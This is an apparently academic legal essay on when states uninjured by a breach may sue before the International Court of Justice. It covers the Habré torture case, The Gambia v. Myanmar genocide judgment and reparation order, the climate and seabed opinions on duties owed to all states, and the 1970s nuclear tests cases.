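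The example shows that common interest alone is a weak test. Crawford wondered whether any international duty lacks some collective purpose, and it is hard to think of many that do. The structural criterion is more precise but includes trivial duties. It also fits poorly with the Court's own list, which includes aggression, because aggression always has a particular victim state. A test of importance would exclude the reports but still cover aggression. However, judges would need some way to measure importance, and if that measure is peremptory status, the test leads back to Cassese's view.

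Commentators disagree about which criteria the Court now uses. Urs thinks the judges relied only on common interest in the climate opinion. Chen thinks they also relied on importance without naming it. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that the structural criterion may be implicit as well, because a breach of duties about a common good often affects no single state.

The Court also noted in its torture and genocide judgments that if only specially affected states could sue, often no state would be able to. The majority rejected a similar argument in 1966. Chen regards the Court's point as a description of what standing for uninjured states achieves, not a test for it, since an uninjured state may sue even when an injured one exists. That seems right, although the lack of any other claimant can be a good reason to read a treaty generously.

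Another approach is to ask how central the duty is to the treaty. Claus Kress, the judge Myanmar appointed for the Rohingya case, distinguished duties central to the common interest from those "markedly peripheral" to it. In the climate opinion, the Court referred at one point to the "main" duties to cut emissions, which Chen sees as a possible new standard. Such a limit would address the concern, which Chen takes from the scholar Xiao Mao, that any party to the Genocide Convention could sue another merely because the other's criminal code defined genocide slightly differently.

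It is not always obvious which obligations are central. Judge Xue has argued that the Committee against Torture exists to serve the parties' common interest, and it can do little without information, so the duty to report to it may be central even though it looks peripheral. On balance, a test that combines common interest with importance fits the Court's examples best, provided that something like a stable climate can count as important as well as an individual's rights, but it still leaves judges a great deal of discretion.

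Asada warns that this uncertainty could destabilise relations between states, because a government that breaches such a duty may face lawsuits, and perhaps countermeasures, from any other state. He would rather the Commission develop criteria than publish a list, which people might wrongly take as complete. The Commission added the subject to its long-term programme in 2025. States negotiating a new treaty can avoid much of the problem by including a provision that every party may complain of a breach. Even the majority in 1966 would have accepted this solution.

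## How an uninjured state can sue: the torture and genocide cases

Neither the Convention against Torture nor the Genocide Convention expressly lets a party sue over a breach that did it no harm. The International Court of Justice has nevertheless allowed such claims under both treaties, because it infers from each treaty's purpose that the parties owe its duties to one another collectively. In November 2026 this inference led to the Court's first finding that a state had committed genocide and its first order of reparation at the request of an uninjured state.

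### Belgium v. Senegal

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission of inquiry later blamed his government for some 40,000 deaths. When rebels overthrew him, he fled to Senegal. Survivors accused him of torture before the Senegalese courts in 2000, but the courts decided they had no jurisdiction over torture committed by a foreigner abroad. Other survivors filed complaints in Belgium, where an investigating judge issued an arrest warrant in 2005. Senegal neither extradited Habré nor tried him, and Belgium sued Senegal in 2009.

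The Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to make a preliminary inquiry and then submit the case to its prosecutors, unless it extradites him. Article 30, the treaty's compromissory clause, lets a party take a dispute to the Court if negotiation fails and the two sides cannot agree on arbitration within six months.

Belgium partly presented itself as having a special interest in the case. It had opened its own criminal case and asked for extradition, and some of the complainants were Belgian citizens, although Senegal objected that none had been Belgian at the time of the torture. The judges chose not to decide whether any of this gave Belgium a special interest, and based its standing only on its being a party to the treaty.

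The Court started from the preamble to the Convention against Torture, in which the parties declare their wish to make the struggle against torture more effective throughout the world. It inferred that they share an interest in preventing torture and in denying torturers impunity. A state's duties to inquire and prosecute apply to any suspect present in its territory, regardless of the suspect's or victims' nationality or where the torture happened. Every other party therefore has an interest in that state carrying them out. The Court held that this common interest implies that the state owes the duties to all the other parties, and that any of them may demand an end to a breach.

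Whether a shared interest gives a state a right to sue is controversial. Judge Xue dissented partly because she thought a common interest in compliance does not by itself entitle a state to sue. She also pointed out that the Convention allows parties to opt out of Article 30, which would be strange if its drafters had meant every party to be able to sue every other. But the opt-out concerns the Court's jurisdiction, and a state that opts out still owes the same duties to the same parties. Judge Skotnikov agreed that Belgium could sue, but would have relied on Belgium's special connection to the case.

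Belgium won, and the judges unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court in Dakar, which sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016.

The Court decided only who may sue over a treaty duty owed to the other parties, and left open who may sue over a duty owed to every state. Belgium had also argued that Senegal breached customary international law by failing to prosecute Habré for crimes against humanity and other crimes. The Court found that it had no jurisdiction over that claim, because the two governments were not yet in dispute about it when Belgium filed. Under the treaty, Belgium could complain only of Senegal's conduct after Belgium joined in 1999.

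### The Gambia's standing

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State, home to much of the country's Rohingya minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to neighbouring Bangladesh. On 11 November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under Article IX of the Genocide Convention. It was the first case an uninjured state had brought under that treaty, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

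The Gambia acted with the political and financial support of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states. Myanmar argued that the case was inadmissible because the organisation was the real claimant and only states can be parties before the Court. The judges unanimously disagreed. They held that The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own dispute with Myanmar, and that its motives and source of funding did not matter. This part of the ruling is important for small countries, which could seldom afford seven years of litigation over an injury to others.

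Myanmar also denied that there was a dispute. An uninjured state has no dispute with the wrongdoer until it complains to that government, so it has to do this before filing. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before it filed, and Myanmar did not answer. The Court held that in the circumstances this silence was enough to show that the two governments disagreed.

The objection to standing was more fundamental. Myanmar (2021) argued in its written pleadings that the text and drafting history of the Convention ruled out an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit in the public interest. It also argued that even if uninjured parties had some standing, it was subsidiary to that of a specially affected party. Here that was Bangladesh, which had received the refugees and which Myanmar called the "most natural State" to bring the case.

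Bangladesh, however, had joined the Convention with a reservation to Article IX that keeps any dispute involving it from going to the Court unless all the parties to the dispute consent. If Myanmar were right, that reservation would have protected Myanmar from a claim by any of the other parties to the Convention. There is still a case for putting the affected state first, because Bangladesh had to negotiate with Myanmar over the refugees' return, and a lawsuit by a distant government could interfere with those talks. That might justify asking an outside state to consult the affected state before suing, but it would hardly justify barring all other states from suing when the affected state cannot.

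In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected both versions of the objection by fifteen votes to one. It relied on its 1951 advisory opinion on reservations to the Convention, where it had written that the parties to such a treaty have no interests of their own and "merely have, one and all, a common interest" in achieving its purposes. The Court concluded, as it had in the torture case, that any party could invoke the responsibility of any other without showing a special interest. The arrival of refugees in Bangladesh did not affect the other parties' right to assert the common interest, so the Court saw no need to discuss Bangladesh's reservation.

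It also did not matter that none of the victims was Gambian. Traditionally, a state may sue over the mistreatment of people abroad only if they are its own nationals. But governments often commit genocide against their own citizens, and a nationality requirement would leave most of those victims with no state to bring a claim for them. The judges also found nothing in Article IX that limits which parties can bring a dispute.

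This reasoning is closer to the 1966 *South West Africa* judgment than it looks. The 1966 majority treated compromissory clauses as a means of enforcing existing rights, and the Court did not reject that view in 2022. It found the right The Gambia needed in the duties themselves, which Myanmar owed to it as a fellow party, and used Article IX only for jurisdiction. The difference is that judges now conclude more readily that a state owes a duty to each of the other parties.

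Judge Xue was again the dissenter. In her view, the 1951 passage explained how far states could modify their commitments under the Convention and did not concern who could sue. She also thought *Belgium v. Senegal* was a poor precedent, because Belgium had its own criminal case to pursue while The Gambia had no link with the Rohingya. This fairly describes the facts in 2012, but the Court had expressly declined to rely on them. Her first objection is stronger, because a statement about a treaty's purpose can support several conclusions about enforcement, including that the parties should act together through the United Nations.

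Kress, Myanmar's appointee, sided with the majority on standing. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, Kress (2022) treated the phrase "non-injured State" as a point of terminology. Lawyers sometimes speak of a *préjudice juridique*, or legal injury, which a state suffers whenever someone breaches a duty owed to it, even if it loses nothing. The Gambia was injured in that sense, but not as the Articles on State Responsibility use the term. Under either definition, Kress saw no need for it to prove a separate interest before invoking the collective one. The distinction could matter for countermeasures, which injured states have a clear right to take, but he noted that this question was not before the Court.

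### The genocide judgment

After hearings in January 2026, the Court gave judgment on 19 November. Article II of the Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The Gambia alleged four kinds of act: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, and preventing births. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the judges accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died and found that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, but did not consider the allegation about births conclusively proved.

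Intent was the difficult issue, because governments rarely announce that they mean to destroy a people. The International Court of Justice will infer it from a pattern of conduct only if genocidal intent is the "only reasonable inference". The way the judges organised their ruling, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), shows that they examined discrimination and hate speech before the attacks, the selection of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and the targeting of children. They also considered the burning of villages together with the organised resettlement of other people on the land.

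Myanmar said its forces had been fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The Court accepted that those attacks happened but found much of what followed inconsistent with a campaign against insurgents. It said it was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population.

The votes on the main questions were as follows:

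| Question | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks? | Yes | 9–6 |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes | 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws that the Convention requires? | Yes | 14–1 |
| Did it directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide? | No | 14–1 |

Six judges, including Xue and Kress, wrote a joint dissent. They did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed grave violations of human rights, but they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain what happened. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), argues that the disagreement was mainly about evidence. In Bosnia's and Croatia's genocide cases against Serbia, the Court could build on the judgments of the UN criminal tribunal for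 the former Yugoslavia. In the Myanmar case, it relied mainly on material from UN investigators. The dissenters thought that this material, even if entirely true, did not rule out other explanations, and they accused the majority of relaxing the standard while still stating it.

This matters especially for uninjured states, because they usually have no witnesses or records of their own. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, reports in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that it gave the parties 40 detailed witness statements, as well as analytical reports on subjects such as hate speech on Facebook. The judges gave this evidence considerable weight. If the judges had insisted on findings by a criminal court, The Gambia would probably have had to wait for someone else to convict the generals.

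Eleven other countries, including Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Maldives, intervened in the proceedings. Any party to a treaty may intervene in this way when the Court is interpreting that treaty. It may argue about what the treaty means but makes no claim of its own, so intervening is a cheaper and less confrontational way for uninjured states to take part than suing.

### Reparation for the Rohingya

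The Gambia also needed the right to ask for remedies. Its requests for an end to the breach and for guarantees against repetition were fairly uncontroversial, because Article 48 clearly covers both. On this basis the Court ordered Myanmar to enact the missing legislation. It also ordered Myanmar to investigate everyone reasonably suspected of acts contrary to the Convention and, where warranted, to prosecute and punish them.

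The 2022 judgment left open whether an uninjured state can claim reparation for past harm. The International Law Commission wrote that its own Article 48(2)(b), which allows such a state to claim reparation on behalf of others, "involves a measure of progressive development", meaning that the clause was partly a proposal for new law.

The drafters had little state practice to record. States had traditionally claimed reparation for themselves or their own nationals, and those that complained on behalf of others usually asked only for the abuse to stop. Belgium, for instance, wanted Habré tried but asked for no money for Chadian survivors. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), find one arguable exception, the Netherlands' case against Russia over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia seized in 2013. But the ship flew the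 Dutch flag, so the Netherlands was itself injured. Myanmar relied on this lack of practice. Hofbauer and Janig add that the procedural conditions for claiming reparation on behalf of others were equally unclear.

The Court considered The Gambia's standing to request remedies in paragraphs 581 to 590 of its judgment, and it allowed the claim for reparation. A state in The Gambia's position "cannot seek reparation for itself" (para. 610), but it can seek reparation for the Rohingya. No international court was known to have ordered this before at the request of an uninjured state. The earlier genocide judgments offered no model, because Bosnia and Croatia had sued over attacks on their own people, and the Court did not find in either case that Serbia had itself committed genocide. Moffett (2026) points out in *Repairing a Genocide* that although survivors of atrocities have received reparation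 before, no earlier scheme explicitly based eligibility on a state's commission of genocide.

An order by an international court supports Article 48(2)(b) better than a clause in an advisory opinion does. It is only one judgment, about the gravest of crimes, and it does not show that governments generally accept the rule, but it gives later claimants firmer authority to cite than a proposal.

The Court dealt with reparation in paragraphs 605 to 626. It ordered restitution first, which requires Myanmar to restore, as far as possible, the situation that existed before the wrong. Displaced Rohingya, whether abroad or elsewhere in Myanmar, must be able to return to their homes safely, voluntarily and with dignity. Myanmar must also reunite families, return or replace property, and pay compensation where restitution is not enough.

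The Gambia's most ambitious request was for citizenship for all Rohingya, as a guarantee that the crimes would not recur. The Court refused in paragraph 603, calling the request "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate in the circumstances. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, where the judges cited the "continuing and structural exclusion" of the Rohingya as a reason to fear repetition. Hofbauer and Janig note that in earlier cases the Court had normally presumed that a state would not repeat conduct once judges had declared it wrongful. The Court did not presume this of Myanmar, yet it left the main form of exclusion in place. Judge Brant and Navi Pillay, the judge appointed by The Gambia, criticised the refusal in a joint declaration.

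One defence is that the Genocide Convention forbids the destruction of a group but does not oblige a state to make anyone a citizen, and Article IX gives the Court jurisdiction only over disputes about the Convention. But judges often order a wrongdoer to do things that the breached treaty does not mention, such as paying compensation. For a family that returns to Rakhine without citizenship, the freedom to travel or own land may be no more secure than before 2017.

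### What is left to settle

The amount and method of compensation are still undecided. Within two years, Myanmar must report to the Court on both, and on the restitution it has made. A later phase of the case will then settle these questions.

In earlier judgments the Court usually left the two governments to agree on compensation and said it would decide the amount itself only "failing agreement between the Parties". The Gambia asked for the same formula. According to Botticelli's *‘Settled by the Court’* (2026), the judges instead provided that the amount "shall be settled by the Court", because a state acting in the interest of others cannot bargain on their behalf. Botticelli describes the result as standing without settlement, meaning that The Gambia may litigate for the Rohingya but cannot give up part of what Myanmar owes them.

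That seems a sensible safeguard. An injured state may accept a small payment on its own claim in return for better relations, but The Gambia would be giving up money owed to others. The drawback is that the Court must now assess the compensation itself, and it has little experience with claims on this scale. When it found Uganda responsible in 2005 for abuses in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left the two governments to negotiate the amount. They failed to agree, and in 2022 the Court awarded the Congo 325 million dollars of the more than 11 billion it had claimed.

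In the case against Myanmar, the judges will have to decide how to count victims scattered over several countries and whether some of the money should go to the group as a whole. They ordered compensation for the Rohingya and for individual members, but the Rohingya cannot be parties to the case. Botticelli also observes that other parties to the Convention could in theory bring the same claim. The Court would then have to coordinate proceedings or avoid ordering payment twice.

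Myanmar's cooperation is uncertain. The day after the judgment, its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", as AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). Myanmar cannot appeal. The judges also found that it had disobeyed their 2020 order to preserve evidence, which gives little reason to expect it to obey the new order to take back hundreds of thousands of people and pay them.

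### The cases still in progress

South Africa sued Israel in December 2023, alleging genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. Israel denies this and says it is defending itself after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. At the first hearing, in January 2024, Israel did not contest South Africa's standing, presumably because the 2022 ruling left it little to argue. The Court issued urgent orders that month and again in March and May. These orders protect rights while the case continues. They do not decide whether Israel committed genocide, and the Court has not yet ruled on that question.

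In the newspaper column *Does a win for the Gambia mean a win for South Africa?*, di Giovanni (2026) took the Rohingya judgment as a source of hope for people seeking justice elsewhere. The judgment helps South Africa on remedies, since it confirms that an uninjured state can obtain reparation for victims. It helps less on the main issue, because South Africa must still prove genocidal intent from the facts of a different war. Milanovic notes that changes in the Court's membership and the judges' division over evidence could both affect the outcome.

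Canada and the Netherlands brought a torture case against Syria in June 2023, over the treatment of detainees and others since 2011. They had first tried to negotiate for more than two years because of the conditions in Article 30. In November 2023 the Court ordered Syria to do everything in its power to prevent torture, and to preserve evidence. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, but Syria remains responsible because a change of government does not release a state from its obligations. The Court has not ruled on the merits here either.

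In March 2024, Nicaragua filed a case against Germany, alleging that Germany failed in its own duty to prevent genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel with arms and other aid. This extends the idea further, because both the claimant and the defendant are outsiders to the conflict. In April 2024, the Court refused to issue urgent orders but also refused Germany's request to strike out the case.

### A clause and a group of victims

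All these claimants could rely on a treaty with a compromissory clause that covered the defendant. The generous approach to standing does not help a state that lacks such a clause. China, India and the United States joined the Genocide Convention with reservations to Article IX, its compromissory clause, so The Gambia could not have brought the same case against any of them without that state's consent.

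Each case also concerned people whom the claimant could identify: Habré's prisoners, the Rohingya, Palestinians in Gaza or detainees in Syria. The Court's reasoning on standing depended on the purpose of the treaty rather than on these victims, and governments could also write a treaty to prevent a danger to everyone. The rest of The Gambia's case did need victims, because genocide is by definition an attack on a particular group, and because the judges needed someone to whom Myanmar could return land and pay compensation. A state complaining of a risk that threatened all people equally, and had not yet harmed any of them, could use The Gambia's argument for standing but would have no comparable group on whose behalf to claim reparation.

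## Harm to the climate, the high seas and the seabed

Damage to the open ocean or the atmosphere may occur outside any state's territory and have no identifiable victim, unlike torture and genocide, which have victims even when no government of theirs will sue. Since 2011, international judges have nevertheless begun to treat duties to protect such places as owed to every state, first for the deep seabed and most recently for the climate. Their statements on this point have been very brief.

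### Mining and whaling

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and a private company may mine it only if a state sponsors the project. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which manages this area, asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg what a sponsoring state must do and what it would owe if the mining caused damage. The chamber gave its advisory opinion in February 2011.

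In paragraph 180 the judges considered who could claim compensation for damage to the seabed or the ocean above it. They wrote that each party to the Law of the Sea Convention "may also be entitled" to claim, because duties to preserve the environment there have an *erga omnes* character. As Asada notes, they cited Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility in support.

The sentence is tentative and rather loose. The judges used the term for duties owed to all states (*erga omnes*) but limited the claim to parties to the Convention, which better fits duties owed to all parties to a treaty (*erga omnes partes*). Under Article 48, an uninjured state cannot claim for itself, but the judges did not say on whose behalf it would claim. The beneficiary would presumably be mankind.

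In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice over a programme that killed whales in the Southern Ocean. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits for scientific research, and Australia argued that Japan was abusing this exception. Australia claims rights over some of the waters involved, so it could have argued that it was specially affected. But when Judge Bhandari asked at the hearings what injury Australia had suffered, its lawyers replied that it was defending an interest it shared with every other party to the convention.

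The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not explain why Australia could sue, or say whether the duties were *erga omnes partes*. Japan had not objected to Australia's standing, and Chen cites the jurist Giorgio Gaja's view that the Court therefore ignored the issue. This suggests that the defendant has to raise an objection to standing. The Court's silence also makes the case weak authority for any general rule, although Australia won without showing an injury.

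### What the Court said about the climate

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what follows if they cause significant harm. The court replied unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) mostly addresses the first question. The court found that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. A state breaks the law if it fails to take appropriate action, for example by not regulating companies that emit greenhouse gases, but not merely because emissions come from its territory.

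In paragraphs 439 to 443, the Court considered who may complain. It looked at what the climate duties protect, although some governments had argued instead that climate change affects human rights duties that the Court already regarded as owed to all (*erga omnes*). It observed in paragraph 440 that "certain rules of international law relating to global common goods" may create duties *erga omnes*. All states have a common interest in protecting shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The Court concluded that duties to protect the climate system and the rest of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions are *erga omnes*, and singled out the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.

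The Court then held that the parties' duties under the 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement are *erga omnes partes*, because the parties to both had called climate change a "common concern of humankind" and had sought a global response. In the next paragraph, it cited its own torture and genocide judgments in support.

That paragraph may also set a limit, because the Court referred there only to the "main mitigation obligations", meaning the principal duties to cut emissions. Jackson and Paddeu ask whether this narrows the earlier statement or just illustrates it. If it narrows it, an uninjured party could not complain that a developed country had failed to provide the money it owes developing countries under the Paris Agreement.

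Chow (2021), in *On Obligations Erga Omnes Partes*, had already warned that the Court's approach could extend to many kinds of multilateral treaty. According to Chen, Chow identifies the duties central to a treaty's purpose by asking whether the treaty allows reservations to them. This test does not help with the climate treaties, because both forbid all reservations. The question was still open in August 2026, when the Centre for International Law in Singapore held a roundtable on it, *Are All International Climate Obligations Erga Omnes?* (CIL-NUS, 2026).

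In paragraph 442 the Court said that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of the customary duties, and any treaty party may do so for a breach of the treaty duties. In paragraph 443 it adopted the remedies in Article 48(2), so an uninjured state can demand an end to the breach but can claim reparation only for the benefit of others.

Although the Court observed that in general all states suffer from climate change, a state has less to prove if it claims as an uninjured state. It does not need to prove any damage if it only wants the breach to stop, because the Court said that a state can be responsible whether or not its act causes harm. To get compensation for its own flooded coast, it would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the defendant's breach and the flooding.

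The Court gave less guidance on which states are injured. The General Assembly had asked specifically about small island states, some of which may lose much of their land to the sea. The judges said only that "specially affected" states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states. Judge Yusuf criticised them for not examining whether island states, or the poorest countries, count as injured under Article 42.

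### From treaties to custom

The Court inferred Belgium's and The Gambia's standing to sue from the purpose of the treaty each relied on, but customary law has no preamble from which to infer a purpose. Before 2025 the Court had described several customary duties as owed to all, but had never expressly said that any state could therefore invoke another state's responsibility for breaching them.

This extension matters because a state can stay out of a treaty such as the Paris Agreement, or leave it. Such a state owes nothing under the treaty but still has its customary duties, and any other state may now object if it breaches them. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026), which assesses the opinion a year later, credits the Court with closing this gap between parties and non-parties. Custom may also require more of a state than the treaties do, so complying with the treaties does not automatically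 satisfy its customary duties.

Urs argues that the Court reached this result by analogy. It seems to have reasoned that if the parties to a treaty may enforce duties they owe to one another, all states may enforce duties they owe to all. But in the earlier cases, the interpretation of a particular treaty justified standing, and nothing comparable supports standing under customary law.

That is a fair description of the reasoning, but the result is hard to avoid. The International Law Commission had put both kinds of duty in Article 48 in 2001, and Chen quotes Jackson and Paddeu, who call the Court's move the "logical next step". If a government owes a duty to every state, it would be odd if none of them could demand performance. The weaker part of the argument comes earlier, in paragraph 440, where the Court had to show that states owe the climate duty to everyone.

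States have hardly tested claims of this kind. According to Jackson and Paddeu, the only case based even partly on customary duties owed to all is Nicaragua's against Germany over Gaza. They think this is probably because compromissory clauses are found in treaties, not because states reject customary claims. A claim under custom still needs another basis for the Court's jurisdiction. The Law of the Sea Convention may be more useful for harm to the ocean, because it has compulsory procedures for many disputes and the Court accepted that greenhouse gases can count as marine pollution under it.

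### Is the reasoning too thin?

Urs mainly objects that the Court reached such far-reaching conclusions in five short paragraphs. Its only authority that rules about common goods can create duties owed to all was a 2022 commentary by the International Law Commission. The Commission had referred to "common spaces, in particular common heritage regimes", and had relied on paragraph 180 of the seabed opinion. The Court's finding about the atmosphere therefore derives, through the Commission, from one tentative sentence about the ocean. The Court did not explain why "common spaces" had become "global common goods".

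Urs also calls the citation misleading, because the Commission's members disagreed in 2018 over whether the duty to protect the atmosphere is owed to all. The objection has some force. Unlike the seabed, the atmosphere is not governed by a common heritage regime, so what the Commission wrote in 2022 did not clearly settle that disagreement.

Urs expects this brevity to make states more reluctant to let the Court decide environmental disputes. A government that doesn't know which of its duties are owed to everyone can't know how many states might sue it. Japan's conduct after the whaling case gives this prediction some support. In 2015 Japan changed its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea, and in 2019 it left the whaling convention. But Japan was reacting to a defeat, and a careful explanation of Australia's standing would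 probably not have changed its response. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, had no general acceptance to withdraw when the Court gave its climate opinion.

The best defence of the opinion is that its conclusion was sound even though the Court did not argue for it well. Jackson and Paddeu also find the reasoning underdeveloped, but show that it can fit the Court's earlier approach if the reasoning implicitly includes the structural criterion alongside common interest. The Court could also have drawn on the views of Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz and James Crawford, who each led the Commission's work on state responsibility and had both taken the view that some environmental duties are owed to all.

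Papadaki defends the opinion's generality. The judges understood their task as explaining the law for all states, not deciding whether a particular government had broken it, and she describes the result as "scaffolding" on which later courts and lawyers can build. Judge Nolte was less comfortable, saying that the opinion sometimes brought the Delphic oracle to mind and that it remained to be seen whether people would wrongly take it as encouragement to litigate where political will was lacking.

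Pezzano (2026) uses the opinion to distinguish duties owed to all from peremptory norms. The Court held that states owe the climate duties to everyone, but did not say that these duties are peremptory. This counts against Cassese's view that the two categories coincide, and so removes one obstacle for a state that complains of a global danger.

The conclusion about the climate seems right, but the lack of a test will matter as soon as a state makes the same claim about something else. The International Law Commission may eventually supply a test. In 2025 Japan welcomed Asada's proposal for a study as timely, and on 30 July 2026 the Commission added the subject to its current programme and made Asada Special Rapporteur for it, the member who prepares the reports that the others debate.

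Asada wants the Commission to consider criteria for identifying these duties, and also what happens when several states sue over the same breach. For example, if the first state asks only for the breach to stop, it is unclear whether a second may later claim compensation. Oyarzabal (2026), another member, argues in the Commission's separate project on compensation that breaches of such duties pose distinct problems. Such studies usually take years, so a court may have to decide some of these questions first.

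### How far "global common goods" reaches

The Court called the climate system a global common good but did not define "global common good". The term could mean only natural areas outside every state's territory, as the Court's references to the atmosphere and the high seas suggest, or it could mean any condition that benefits all states and that none can secure alone. The example favours the wider meaning, because the 1992 convention defines the climate system to include living things and the solid earth as well as air and water, and much of that lies inside national borders.

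Even on the wider meaning, a state can't win a claim just by pointing to a common good. The Court said that only "certain rules" about such goods create duties owed to all, and Jackson and Paddeu note that it did not explain how to tell which. The existence of a common good also does not by itself create a duty to protect it. The Court first found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and then asked to whom they owe it. A state making a claim about any other good would also have to show first that a duty exists.

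| Shared good | Existing duties that protect it | Has an international court said they are owed to all? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment of the high seas and deep seabed | Duties to protect the marine environment | Yes, in 2011 |
| A stable climate | The customary duty to prevent significant harm, and treaty duties to cut emissions | Yes, in 2025 |
| A world without smallpox | Treaty duties to report outbreaks and not to make biological weapons | No |
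| The survival of the human species | None in those terms, only rules about particular dangers | No |

Like a stable climate, the absence of smallpox is something all states already benefit from and can lose through one another's carelessness. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but one careless laboratory could bring it back. A world free of all disease is a less close comparison, because international law does not require one and no government could guarantee it. Eradicating malaria, for example, would take years of work and money that no state has a duty to every other state to provide.

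The duties that help to keep smallpox away are mostly in treaties. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. Notification serves all the parties, because a government that conceals an outbreak endangers all of them. The parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention declared that they were acting "for the sake of all mankind". A court that followed the reasoning on the climate treaties could well find that the duties under both instruments are *erga omnes partes*. A similar finding under customary law would be harder to reach, because paragraph 440 is about greenhouse gas emissions and the environment, not public health.

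States have an even stronger common interest in human survival than in the climate, the high seas or the seabed. Survival is also at least as important, since much of the reason to protect the climate is to protect people. But no treaty or settled custom contains a general duty not to endanger humanity. In legal argument, survival therefore works better as a reason to treat particular duties as owed to everyone than as the subject of a separate duty.

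The nearest existing rule is the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. It covers risks of harm, and the Court said that severity matters as well as probability. An activity with a small chance of killing everyone might therefore breach it, at least if the harm would spread through the environment. The Court has called this duty *erga omnes* only in connection with greenhouse gases. When a factory threatens a river that flows into one neighbouring country, the state where the factory operates ordinarily owes the duty to that neighbour. But if an activity threatens every country, each is in the neighbour's position and could argue that the duty is owed to it individually, without relying on the idea of a common good.

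Neither argument does much to protect people who do not yet exist. The General Assembly asked about the consequences for present and future generations, but Papadaki points out that the Court did not include "future generations" among the key terms it interpreted. That omission matters less for climate change, which already harms living people, than for extinction, where most of the people who would lose their chance to live have not been born. A state making a claim about extinction would therefore do better to base it on the danger to its present population.

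## Nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice, and the requirement of consent

Nuclear weapons cases are the closest precedent for litigation over a technology that could harm everyone. The International Court of Justice has dealt with them in three main rounds: two lawsuits against France in the 1970s, an advisory opinion in 1996, and the cases that the Marshall Islands filed in 2014. The Court has not decided whether an uninjured state can sue over nuclear weapons, because every lawsuit ended on other grounds.

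### France's tests in the Pacific

Between 1966 and 1972 France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. The Court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1973) lists New Zealand's claims, some of which concerned its own rights. New Zealand objected to radioactive material entering its territory, the harm and anxiety this caused there, and interference with its use of the high seas.

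New Zealand also argued that the tests violated the rights of "all members of the international community" to be free from tests that produce fallout and from unjustified radioactive contamination of the environment. The Court had decided Barcelona Traction, with its passage on duties owed to all states, only three years earlier.

A claim for damage would have been hard to prove. France maintained that its fallout had never endangered anyone's health in Australia or New Zealand, and several scientific bodies in those countries had reached similar conclusions. The wider claim had a practical advantage because a general ban on such tests, if one existed, might apply whether or not the fallout hurt anybody.

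In June 1973 the judges voted eight to six for an urgent order that France should avoid tests depositing fallout on New Zealand's territory. They needed only evidence that did not rule out irreparable damage there. They saw no need for an order protecting the rights New Zealand claimed in common with other states. France refused to take part in the case and carried out two more series of tests, in 1973 and 1974.

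France maintained that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. France had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1966, but not for "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". Australia and New Zealand relied mainly on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France considered to have lapsed with the League of Nations. The judges never had to settle this, because in 1974 French officials began announcing that the tests would move underground. The President told a press conference in July that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975.

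In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements bound it to stop its nuclear tests, although Australia's attorney-general thought they fell well short of a commitment. The Court reasoned that a state is bound by a public promise if it intends to be, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. France had made its promise to the whole international community. Because Australia had sued to stop the tests, its claim "no longer has any object", and the Court dismissed it by nine votes to six. New Zealand's case ended the same way.

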